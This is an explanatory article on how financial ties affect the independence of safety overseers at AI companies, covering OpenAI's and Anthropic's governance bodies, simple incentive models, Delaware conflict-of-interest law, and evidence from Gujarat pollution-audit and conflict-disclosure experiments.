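# Financial ties and the independence of safety overseers at AI companies

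## Who oversees safety at AI companies, and what counts as a financial tie

An overseer of an AI company is a person or body formally tasked with checking the company's decisions about safety or its public mission. A financial tie is any link through which an overseer, or the organisation the overseer serves, gains or loses money from those decisions. Advanced AI systems are very expensive to build, and the investors, suppliers and employees who bear the cost expect a return. An overseer may have to delay the product that would provide that return. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have each set up special bodies with that possibility in mind, but their main competitors have not.

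Ordinary company law is the reason for wanting such a body. Shareholders elect directors and can remove or sue them, and companies often pay directors partly in shares. When Anthropic announced its own arrangements in 2023, it argued that all of these mechanisms push directors towards the shareholders' financial interests, while people outside the company, who would suffer from a dangerous AI system, have no comparable influence over the board. Both companies are therefore public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. This legally allows a board to put safety ahead of profit, but gives the public no way to make it do so. Anthropic named this gap as its reason for adding a second body above the directors.

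### The overseers and their powers

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI's commercial company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Bret Taylor chairs the Foundation's board. The other directors listed in *Our structure* are Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and the chief executive, Sam Altman. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who head the financial companies Nubank and BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests until 2021, joined the Foundation's board in September. The two boards have the same members, except that Kolter and Christiano attend the commercial company's board as observers without a vote.

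The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board has the strongest power. Kolter chairs it, and its members include Christiano and, according to Inside Philanthropy, D'Angelo. Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, the committee can demand changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) also reports that if the committee does nothing, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee's veto therefore has an effect only if members learn of a problem in time and choose to step in.

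Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares, elects four of the company's seven directors through Class T stock, a special share with no claim on profits. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before listing its shares in November 2026, the co-founders hold 50.1% of that vote through their own company, the Founder LLC. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

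Four trustees were serving in October 2026: Neil Buddy Shah, chair of the trust and head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the fifth place had been empty since August.

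The board also had an empty seat. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter from early October, lists Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan as the trust's directors, with Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi in the seats that shareholders filled. The trust had not replaced Jay Kreps, who resigned in May. It was entitled to a majority, but its directors therefore held only three of the six votes, and under the charter then in force the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest.

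It is also unclear whether a release decision would reach Anthropic's board. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had found nothing in the prospectus explicitly requiring executives to defer to the board on such a question.

These bodies would act at very different speeds. The Safety and Security Committee could order a halt to a release directly. The trustees can advise, and they can elect and remove directors, so to stop a model against management's wishes they would need a willing board, and might first have to change the board. The directors' finances therefore matter too, since directors may have a stake even if the trustees who select them do not. Advisers such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only recommend. People inside a company can easily miss these differences. In October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety staff,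 Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. It addresses the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council as all responsible for overseeing safety, although the memorandum gives the power to halt a release to the committee.

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have no outside body of either sort. Google DeepMind is a subsidiary of Alphabet, and its internal safety councils consist of its own executives and researchers. Meta and Microsoft have ordinary boards that shareholders elect, and at Meta the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the votes. Elon Musk controls xAI, which gave up public benefit status in 2024. Members of an internal council can be expert and well informed, but they receive their salaries, and usually shares, from the company whose plans they review.

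### Kinds of financial tie

Shares and pay are the most familiar financial ties. A director who owns stock loses money when a product delay lowers the share price. Anthropic has tried to rule this out for its trustees. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, it said that trustees hold no equity, take no share of profits and are paid only for their time and service. That pay does not rise with the share price, but it ends with the trustee's one-year term, so a trustee who relied on the money would have some reason to want another term. The existing trustees fill the seats, so at least management does not make that decision.

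An overseer can also have money in another business that deals or competes with the AI company. Taylor, the chair of both OpenAI boards, runs an AI startup called Sierra, according to Inside Philanthropy. If a director's own firm buys an AI company's models, sells to it or competes with it for customers, the AI company's decisions about prices or release dates can change the value of that firm, even if the director owns no shares in the AI company.

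Financial ties can also be indirect. An overseer may manage an investment fund that holds the company's shares, or lead a charity that receives donations from the company. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, separate from the trust, that will give money to philanthropic organisations. A grant from that fund to an organisation led by an overseer would be an indirect tie, even though the overseer would not personally receive the money.

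Some investors are also suppliers. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers financing to help pay for it, and in November 2026 it also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Those shares carry no vote on general matters. Any leverage suppliers have comes from contracts that set when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner adds that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

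The last kind of tie is the compute commitment, a contract to pay for chips, data centres or cloud services over future years. Anthropic's commitments stood at roughly $900 billion by Zinner's reading of the final prospectus, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Mowshowitz puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. Four such quarters would bring in $67.2 billion, slightly less than the payments due in that year. Revenue was growing fast and the share sale raised about $117 billion after costs, so Anthropic was in no danger of missing its payments. But a model held back for six months earns nothing during that time, while the payments continue. Even a director with no investments has to take that into account when considering a delay.

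### Ties of the person and ties of the institution

Some financial ties are personal, such as a director's shares, a trustee's fee or a private stake in a startup. Others, such as a compute commitment, belong to the company and affect overseers through the duties of their office. The usual remedies work for personal ties, because an overseer can sell the shares, recuse themselves from the vote, or resign and be replaced. They don't remove a company's tie, which any replacement would inherit.

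The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest case. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, a stake then worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Even a member of the Safety and Security Committee who owned nothing in OpenAI would serve a charity whose resources depend on the company's value. OpenAI presents the stake as a strength because it links the Foundation's resources to the company's long-term success, and a charity with that much invested does have a great deal to lose from a disaster. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law whom Stokel-Walker also interviewed, thinks the 2025 settlement offers better protection than earlier proposals, but she worries about directors who sit on both boards because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

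Anthropic's trust has no such stake, because its special share pays nothing. The institutional ties belong to the company itself, whose directors the trust elects.

### Disinterested, independent and recused

Lawyers distinguish between being disinterested and being independent, which people often treat as the same thing. An overseer is disinterested if he or she has no personal financial stake in the decision at hand, and independent if he or she is free of control or influence by the people under oversight. Delaware courts, whose law governs both OpenAI Group and Anthropic, assess the two separately. A director who owns no shares can be disinterested but not independent if the chief executive is a friend, gave the director the job or could affect the director's future career.

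Anthropic describes its trustees in its filing as "financially disinterested", and nothing on the public record contradicts that. Their independence is harder for outsiders to establish. The company's board picked the first trustees in 2023, and Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing them could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. The trustees now choose their successors in consultation with the company.

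Two events in 2026 involved ties to Anthropic that the word "disinterested" does not cover. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. No one has shown that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee, but the move shows that a trustee can go on to a senior post at the company, which a ban on holding shares does not prevent. Stubbs's tie predated his joining the trust. As Harvard's adviser on AI, he had helped secure access to several companies' models, including Claude, and he joined the trust less than three weeks after Harvard announced he was leaving that role, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). This is the kind of prior relationship that a test of independence covers,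 but it is a weak one, since he was acting for the customer and the newspaper reports no personal gain.

Recusal means stepping out of a discussion or vote because of a conflict of interest. Christiano is an example from government. He is a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US agency that evaluates advanced models, and the OpenAI Foundation stated on his appointment that he would recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations. This removes the conflict, but the agency loses his help with evaluations, which had been a large part of his work there. Recusal always involves such a loss, and the loss is greatest with the people who know the most. Recusal also suits conflicts that are limited to specific matters. A director whose fortune depended on the company's overall success would have to step out of nearly every discussion and vote.

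### How to judge whether an overseer held

Formal powers and clean finances are visible before any crisis, and they do not settle how an overseer will behave in one. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and overseers deserve the same treatment. Four questions do most of the work:

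1. Did money and safety conflict?
2. Did the overseer act?
3. Did the action hold?
4. Did the overseer keep its powers afterwards?

The first question is often the hardest to answer. A dispute at an AI company may be about personalities, candour or strategy, and an episode in which safety required no sacrifice is no evidence of how an overseer behaves when it does. The second question can miss successful oversight, since a committee that privately persuades executives to drop a risky plan leaves the same public record as one that never looked. Because companies need not make much of their governance public, as Aprill complains, an overseer's silence should count neither for nor against it.

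The last two questions are there because an overseer can use its powers exactly as written and still have its decision reversed. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023. He returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

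## Theory: how money can change an overseer's decision

Money can make approval profitable for the overseer, and it can also give other people a reason to reverse a refusal. Selling the overseer's shares deals only with the first problem. Two small models with invented numbers show why.

### A stake in the release

Suppose a company wants to release an AI model that would bring society a total benefit of B. There is a probability p that the release causes a disaster costing H, so the expected harm is pH. A disinterested overseer approves the release if

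B > pH.

Now give the overseer a share s of the company. The release adds V to the company's value, so the overseer gains sV. The overseer would also suffer from a disaster, but would bear only a fraction h of the harm. Approval is privately profitable if

sV > phH.

Suppose a release would produce $10 billion in benefits (B) and raise the company's value by $10 billion (V), but has a 1% chance (p) of causing $2 trillion in harm (H). The expected harm is $20 billion, twice the benefit, so the overseer should block the release. But an overseer who owns 0.01% of the company gains $1 million by approving it. If that person bears a billionth of the harm, their expected loss is $20.

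The overseer may still block the release. Few people would knowingly impose a net loss of $10 billion on others to gain $1 million. An overseer who valued each dollar that others lose at just over a hundredth of a cent would block it.

The stake is more likely to affect the overseer's estimate of p, the chance of a disaster. Nobody can measure that chance precisely when the disaster would be unprecedented, and in this example the release is worth approving if p is below 0.5%. An overseer who owns shares has a reason to find the lower estimates convincing, and can then approve the release in good faith. Researchers have looked for this kind of bias in auditors, who are paid by the clients they audit.

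### When a veto is not worth using

An overseer who sells the shares no longer has the private gain, but may still decide not to use a veto. Suppose a veto would prevent harm D, and there is a probability q that other people reverse it. Trying also costs the overseer influence, C, because an overseer who loses such a fight may be replaced or ignored. The veto is worth using only if

(1 − q)D > C.

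With q = 0.9, D = 20 and C = 5, the veto prevents an expected harm of 2 but costs 5, so an overseer with no stake in the company yields. The veto would be worth trying only if q, the chance of reversal, were below 75%.

Competition reduces D, which weakens the veto further. Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that if only one or two AI companies have such overseers, rivals will take up the profitable projects those companies abandon. If a rival would soon cause three quarters of the same harm, D falls from 20 to 5, and the veto is not worth using even if nobody would reverse it.

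The value of C is also questionable, because an overseer can always claim to be saving influence for a more important occasion. If later vetoes also face a 90% chance of reversal, the overseer would need to expect a future harm of at least 50 to justify protecting influence worth 5. Without that expectation, protecting the influence makes sense only if it is useful in some other way, such as private persuasion.

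### Drift toward profit

Employees, investors and suppliers can all raise the chance that an overseer's decision will be reversed, without offering the overseer anything, as OpenAI's board found in November 2023. Legal scholars call this pressure "amoral drift", a term Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced in 2017. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, sets out their argument, which was about ordinary listed companies. A bidder offers a high price for a company, planning to raise its profits by doing something harmful. Each small shareholder may dislike the plan but sells anyway, knowing that one sale will hardly affect the outcome. Directors who want to keep control therefore adopt the harmful strategy before a bidder can.

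A public benefit corporation gives directors more freedom to refuse such a bid. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Gadinis said the offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong owner. A public benefit charter is meant to avoid that situation.

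In December 2023, Roberto Tallarita, a legal scholar at Harvard, became the first to apply the idea of amoral drift to AI companies. He argued that because these companies need so much capital, "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". He thought good corporate governance could help for a time, but that government would eventually have to control catastrophic risks.

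The Harvard Law Review chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their missions from the wrong people. Both limited the power of ordinary shareholders but gave shares to employees and to the large technology companies that supplied their computing power. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they have a large stake in future profits and also control something the company cannot do without. Ordinary shareholders can complain or sell, but skilled employees can leave together for a competitor, and a supplier can withhold computers. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. Employees also had a lot of money at stake, since a share sale in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

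This is a convincing account of why q might be high. It is a weaker explanation of what happened at OpenAI, because employees can support a chief executive for reasons unrelated to their shares. The chapter's discussion of OpenAI is also explicitly speculative.

The chapter also finds a gap in who could enforce the duties of Anthropic's trustees. According to the company's legal advisers, the trust agreement allows lawsuits by the company and by groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Shareholders might sue trustees who damage the company, though they have little reason to sue trustees who allow something unsafe but profitable.

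Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, but its founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, which makes a hostile takeover very difficult. The mechanism that worried Hart and Zingales is therefore weak there. Pressure from employees may have grown since the listing, because they can now see the value of their shares change every day. If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees can together overrule the trust, employees also have a formal way to apply that pressure.

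### Selection, information and dependence

Whoever selects the overseers can influence a decision years before it comes up. Suppose well-qualified candidates put the chance of disaster anywhere between 0.1% and 2%. If the selectors prefer candidates whose estimates are below 0.5%, they will get overseers who approve the release in the first model and sincerely believe they are right, even if they own no shares. Fried and Reiter presume that something similar happened at OpenAI after 2023, when the selectors chose new directors partly because they expected them to behave differently from the old board. Reappointment repeats the effect, since an overseer who wants another term has to satisfy the selectors again.

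Overseers also depend on executives and researchers for most of their evidence about p, and many of these people own shares. A disinterested overseer who is told that p is 0.4% when it is actually 1% will reason correctly and still approve the release. OpenAI's board gave a problem of this kind as its reason for dismissing Altman. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) quotes the board's statement that he "was not consistently candid" with it, which hindered its work. Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute why the board dismissed him.

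Fan and Nguyen say the unusual structures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are full of conflicts, and ask whether companies that write a public purpose into their structure neglect ordinary good governance. They propose changing corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. This would give particular directors a clear duty to ask about risks. It would not by itself change the members' shareholdings or the chance that someone reverses their decision, so its effect would depend largely on who sat on the committee and who could remove them.

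An overseer may also serve an institution that needs the company to do well. The OpenAI Foundation held a 26% stake in OpenAI in October 2025, so a release that added $10 billion to the company's value would make the Foundation $2.6 billion richer. No director could keep that money, and a charity whose mission is to benefit humanity should still reject a release with an expected harm of $20 billion. But Fried and Reiter point out that the directors decide which causes the Foundation supports, so a decision that costs the company money also reduces their power to do good. They expect this to make the directors somewhat less willing to sacrifice profit. This could happen even to unselfish directors, if they found it easier to picture the good that $2.6 billion could do than a 1% chance of disaster.

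Fried and Reiter argue that two seemingly reassuring examples of long-term control by a charity, the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk, are poor guides to OpenAI. The Hershey Trust uses the company's profits to support a school, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation funds medical research largely from its company's profits, so in both cases the charity and the other investors want the business to make money. The OpenAI Foundation's mission, however, may require the company to give up profit.

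### The case for overseers with a stake

The first model leaves out an important reason for an owner to be careful, which is that a disaster might also ruin the company. Let W be the value that shareholders would lose. Leaving aside the small personal share of the harm, an owner now gains from approval only if sV > psW. The share s appears on both sides and cancels out, so the condition is simply

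V > pW.

If W is $1 trillion, a 1% chance of disaster costs shareholders $10 billion on average, which equals the gain from the release. Any higher risk would give an overseer who owns shares a reason to block the release. Ownership can therefore reward care, especially if the overseer has to keep the shares for many years. An overseer who can sell soon after the release may take the gain and leave the later loss to the buyer.

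The owner still tolerates more risk than society should. In the example, society should refuse the release if the chance of disaster is above 0.5%, while the owner refuses only above 1%. They differ because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, however much harm other people suffer. Owning shares therefore gives an overseer good reason to prevent accidents that mainly hurt the company, but too little reason to prevent a catastrophe far larger than the company, which is what worries people most about advanced AI.

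A second argument for accepting financial ties is that people who have them often know the field well. Many of the people who best understand advanced AI models learned about them at companies that pay in shares. Venture capitalists, who invest in young companies, also tend to bring expertise and watch the business closely, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. But they are not ideal guardians of safety, because they invest in many companies in the hope that one or two will succeed enormously, which gives them a reason to favour risky strategies.

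An overseer with no stake may also care too little. The same chapter cites research by Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen suggesting that foundation-owned companies do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as "virtual owners". The chapter expresses doubt that Anthropic's trustees will come to feel this way while serving one-year terms.

A company can reward directors for higher profits, but it has no comparable measure of benefit to humanity for rewarding overseers. Critics usually conclude that such overseers will do too little. Fried and Reiter think overseers may also do too much, because investors can't replace them and their incentives aren't tied to the mission. Fried and Reiter call this "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream company.

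When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors who chose their own successors would protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their disagreements privately for about twenty years. In July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The decision harmed investors, as boycotts and lawsuits followed, several US states sold their Unilever securities, and the parent company lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and Israeli-controlled territories, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

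Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. These are the only two companies they know of whose investors could not remove such overseers, which is a very small sample. Fried has also given expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of the conflicts the paper covers. In both cases, other people undid the overseers' actions, which the second model explains at least as well as a lack of financial incentives does. Ben & Jerry's directors might have achieved their aim if Unilever had not been able to bypass them.

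To protect against overseers who do too much, Anthropic lets a large enough majority of its shareholders amend the trust without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch" and think investors would be unlikely to use it if humanity were really at risk. They also accept that it makes the trustees more likely to do too little, which means that it raises q in the second model.

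The case for owning shares is strong for executives, whose job includes making the company succeed, but much weaker for someone who can veto decisions on safety grounds. Shares would make a passive overseer pay more attention to the company's value, but not to harms that fall on everyone else. An overseer who lacks knowledge can hire technical staff and ask for direct access to test results, neither of which requires owning shares.

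The Harvard Law Review chapter considers a possible compromise: giving employees and executives more shares if the company meets its safety goals. It finds two difficulties. First, whoever measures safety would have great influence over pay, and research on similar environmental and social targets has found that executives nearly always meet them. Second, such awards usually cover about three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear.

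### How Delaware law judges a director's conflicts

Delaware courts do not normally second-guess a business decision that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest, so a court has to decide what counts as a conflict. Faegre Drinker's *Keeping Board Actions Conflict-Free*, a law firm's guide to the court decisions, explains that a thin social connection is not enough to cast doubt on a director's independence, but close family ties or financial dependence on a controlling shareholder can be.

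Delaware rewrote part of this law, in Section 144 of Title 8 of the Delaware Code, on March 25, 2025. Many observers saw the change as an attempt to keep companies that were considering moving their legal home to another state, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026). Under the new rules, a "disinterested director" must not be a party to the transaction, have a material interest in it, or have a material relationship with someone who does. The term therefore covers much of what lawyers otherwise call independence.

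The part of these rules that matters most for AI companies is the definition of a material interest, which excludes any benefit that goes to the corporation or its shareholders generally. The $1 million gain of the overseer in the first model would not count, because it comes from a rise in the share price and every other shareholder gains in proportion. The rules protect shareholders from directors who enrich themselves at the company's expense, and were not written for a director who gains alongside the shareholders while the public bears the risk. In any case, a decision to release an AI model is not usually a transaction with a director.

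Section 144 does apply to related-party transactions, such as a contract between an AI company and a startup that one of its directors owns. The director is safe from damages and court orders over the conflict if any one of three conditions holds:

- A majority of the disinterested directors, or of the disinterested members of a board committee, approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence, knowing the material facts.
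- Disinterested shareholders approve it in an informed and uncoerced vote.
- The deal is fair to the company and its shareholders.

The 2025 changes also made it easier to protect most deals with a controlling shareholder. Troutman's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* explains that approval by a committee or by the other shareholders is now enough, whereas earlier court decisions had required both. The definition of a controlling shareholder includes anyone with the right to choose a majority of the board, so it appears to cover both the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, even though the trust has no claim on profits. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the new rules on controlling shareholders in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* in February 2026.

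Two further provisions of Delaware law make it harder to challenge a director. The first applies when the board of a listed company finds that a director meets the stock exchange's independence standards. A court must then presume that the director is disinterested in any deal the director is not a party to. A challenger can overcome this presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship, and outsiders rarely have such facts about a director's private finances. Anthropic's directors can benefit from the presumption now that the company is listed. Under the second provision, being nominated or elected by someone with an interest in a deal is not, by itself, evidence that a director has a conflict. A founder can therefore choose a director who already shares the founder's view of the risks, and that choice alone would not make the director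 conflicted.

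## Experiments and field studies from other industries

An experiment on the overseers of AI companies would be very hard to run. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have special oversight bodies, each with a handful of members, and neither has an obvious reason to let researchers choose those members at random. The best causal evidence on paid overseers therefore comes from industries with many more of them. The strongest study is of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

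### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants and reports to the state regulator, but the factory chooses and pays the auditor. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false readings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Despite the rules, many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and reporting readings they hadn't taken.

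The researchers and the regulator changed the arrangement for a random half of 473 factories during 2009 and 2010. For those factories:

- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, so a factory could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
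- In the second year only, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The remaining factories kept the old system. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of those factories, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

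Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for suspended particulate matter, an air pollutant, and placed 73% in a narrow band just below it. In the back-checks, 59% of readings exceeded the limit and only 19% fell in that band. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new arrangement cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%. Some false reporting continued. At the factories under the new rules, 39% of particulate reports still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

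Audit firms reported differently when they worked under the new rules, so the change did not depend on finding more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Firms that did so were 18 percentage points less likely to report a pollution reading within the legal limit when they worked under the new rules. A stricter comparison within the same firms, which also subtracts the pollution measured by the back-checks, gives a result in the same direction, but it is statistically uncertain because it uses far fewer readings. Roughly 30% of the factories filed no audit in each year, but the main results held when the researchers adjusted for the kinds of factory that failed to file.

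Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the gap, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine, such as the same factories' long records of violations.

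The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions in pollution. More truthful auditing reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to punish it severely. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

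### What each part of the reform can take credit for

The experiment introduced all four changes together, and its sample was too small to test them separately. Randomisation therefore shows only that the combination worked.

There is weaker evidence that two of the parts, pay for accuracy and back-checks, each made auditors more accurate. When pay for accuracy began, at the start of the second year, reported pollution at factories under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, after falling throughout the first year. The bonus could explain the jump, but so could another change at that moment, because the timing wasn't randomised. Under the old rules, where factories still chose and paid their auditors, auditors reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a back-check.

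No evidence isolates the effect of random assignment or the central pool, the two changes that cut the financial tie between factory and auditor. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depended on one another. Without checks, a better-paid auditor can still invent readings, and an auditor who is checked but must attract clients still has a reason to be known as lenient. This reasoning is persuasive, but the trial did not test it. The Gujarat results do not prove that overseers become reliable once the people they oversee stop paying them, because the auditors who improved also knew that someone might repeat their measurements.

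The Gujarat study also provides little evidence about sincere bias, the main concern in the model of an overseer who owns shares. An auditor who writes down a number without taking a sample is knowingly making it up, not convincing himself that a comforting estimate is true. Laboratory experiments on disclosure are more relevant to sincere bias because some of them asked people privately what they believed.

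### The coin-jar experiment

Disclosure is the cheapest response to a conflict of interest, since nobody has to give up any money. It is supposed to work by making the audience more skeptical. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation, gives a full account of an experiment testing this idea, which he published with George Loewenstein and Don Moore in 2005.

The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some, the estimators, guessed the value of six jars of coins, which they saw for about ten seconds from about three feet away. They earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. Others were advisers, who could examine each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and sent the estimator a suggested value. In one group, advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. In two other groups, they earned more, up to $5.50, the further the estimator went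 above the true value. Estimators in only one of these two groups saw a note in large type under each suggestion explaining how the adviser was paid.

The jars held $18.16 on average. The table gives the average results per jar.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
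| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers suggested about $7 more than they privately believed when their conflict was disclosed, compared with about $3 more when it was not. Cain thinks advisers may exaggerate to offset the scepticism they expect, or may feel that misleading people is acceptable once they have been warned, which he calls moral licensing.

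Estimators allowed somewhat for the conflict, but their extra caution was smaller than the extra exaggeration and was not statistically significant. They seem to have had trouble ignoring a number once they had seen it. In a separate test by Cain and Moore, 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the figure came from someone who wanted an artificially high (or low) answer. The suggested figures pulled the students' answers strongly up or down, and the warnings made no significant difference.

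The coin-jar results are better evidence about advisers than about the people they advise. Nearly everyone underestimated the jars' value, so inflated advice sometimes moved a guess closer to the true amount. With disclosure, the average guess was only two cents from the jars' true average, but individual guesses varied more and so were further off. The fall in estimators' earnings was also only borderline statistically significant.

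Advisers earned a bonus if their private estimates were accurate, so these estimates help show whether any bias was sincere. Advisers who wanted high guesses privately valued the jars slightly more highly, as one would expect if they had partly persuaded themselves. But the difference was small enough to be chance, so the experiment does not show how far money changes honest belief.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore then ran a second experiment to fix some of these weaknesses. The 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four real houses in Pittsburgh, and each estimator kept the same adviser throughout. Advisers suggested an average of about $204,500 when they gained from accurate estimates. When they gained from high estimates, the average rose to $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. A later direct replication also found that disclosure made advice more biased, but that it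 had little or no effect on the people who received the advice.

The moral-licensing explanation looks less certain than the effect on advice. *Licensing via Credentials* is a replication report on the wider theory that good deeds make people feel free to misbehave. It reviews several meta-analyses that show signs of publication bias, meaning that journals had favoured positive results. The average effect was small even before correcting for this bias. One correction left it at 0.18 standard deviations, and another reduced it to about zero. Even if moral licensing turned out to be negligible, advisers would still have the strategic reason to exaggerate.

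### When disclosure helps

Participants in the coin-jar experiment could not refuse their conflict of interest, but professionals often can. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested whether having that choice matters.

The first version of the experiment gave advisers no choice. Each of 97 advisers knew how many dots were filled in on a grid of 900, and sent advice to a partner who could see only nine of the dots. The partner earned $5 for an answer within ten of the truth. The adviser earned $5 if the partner's answer was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. The average advice was 29 dots above the true number without disclosure and 92 above with it, even though partners reported less trust in their advisers after disclosure.

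In the next experiment, with 101 new pairs, advisers could choose between the conflicted pay scheme and one that rewarded them when their partner was accurate. The conflicted scheme was chosen by 63% of advisers whose choice would stay secret, but only 33% of those who had to disclose it. With disclosure, the average advice was 8 dots above the true number, compared with 62 without it, and the share of partners who answered correctly rose from 14% to 35%. Most advisers who turned down the conflicted scheme gave ethical reasons, and on average they earned less than those who accepted it.

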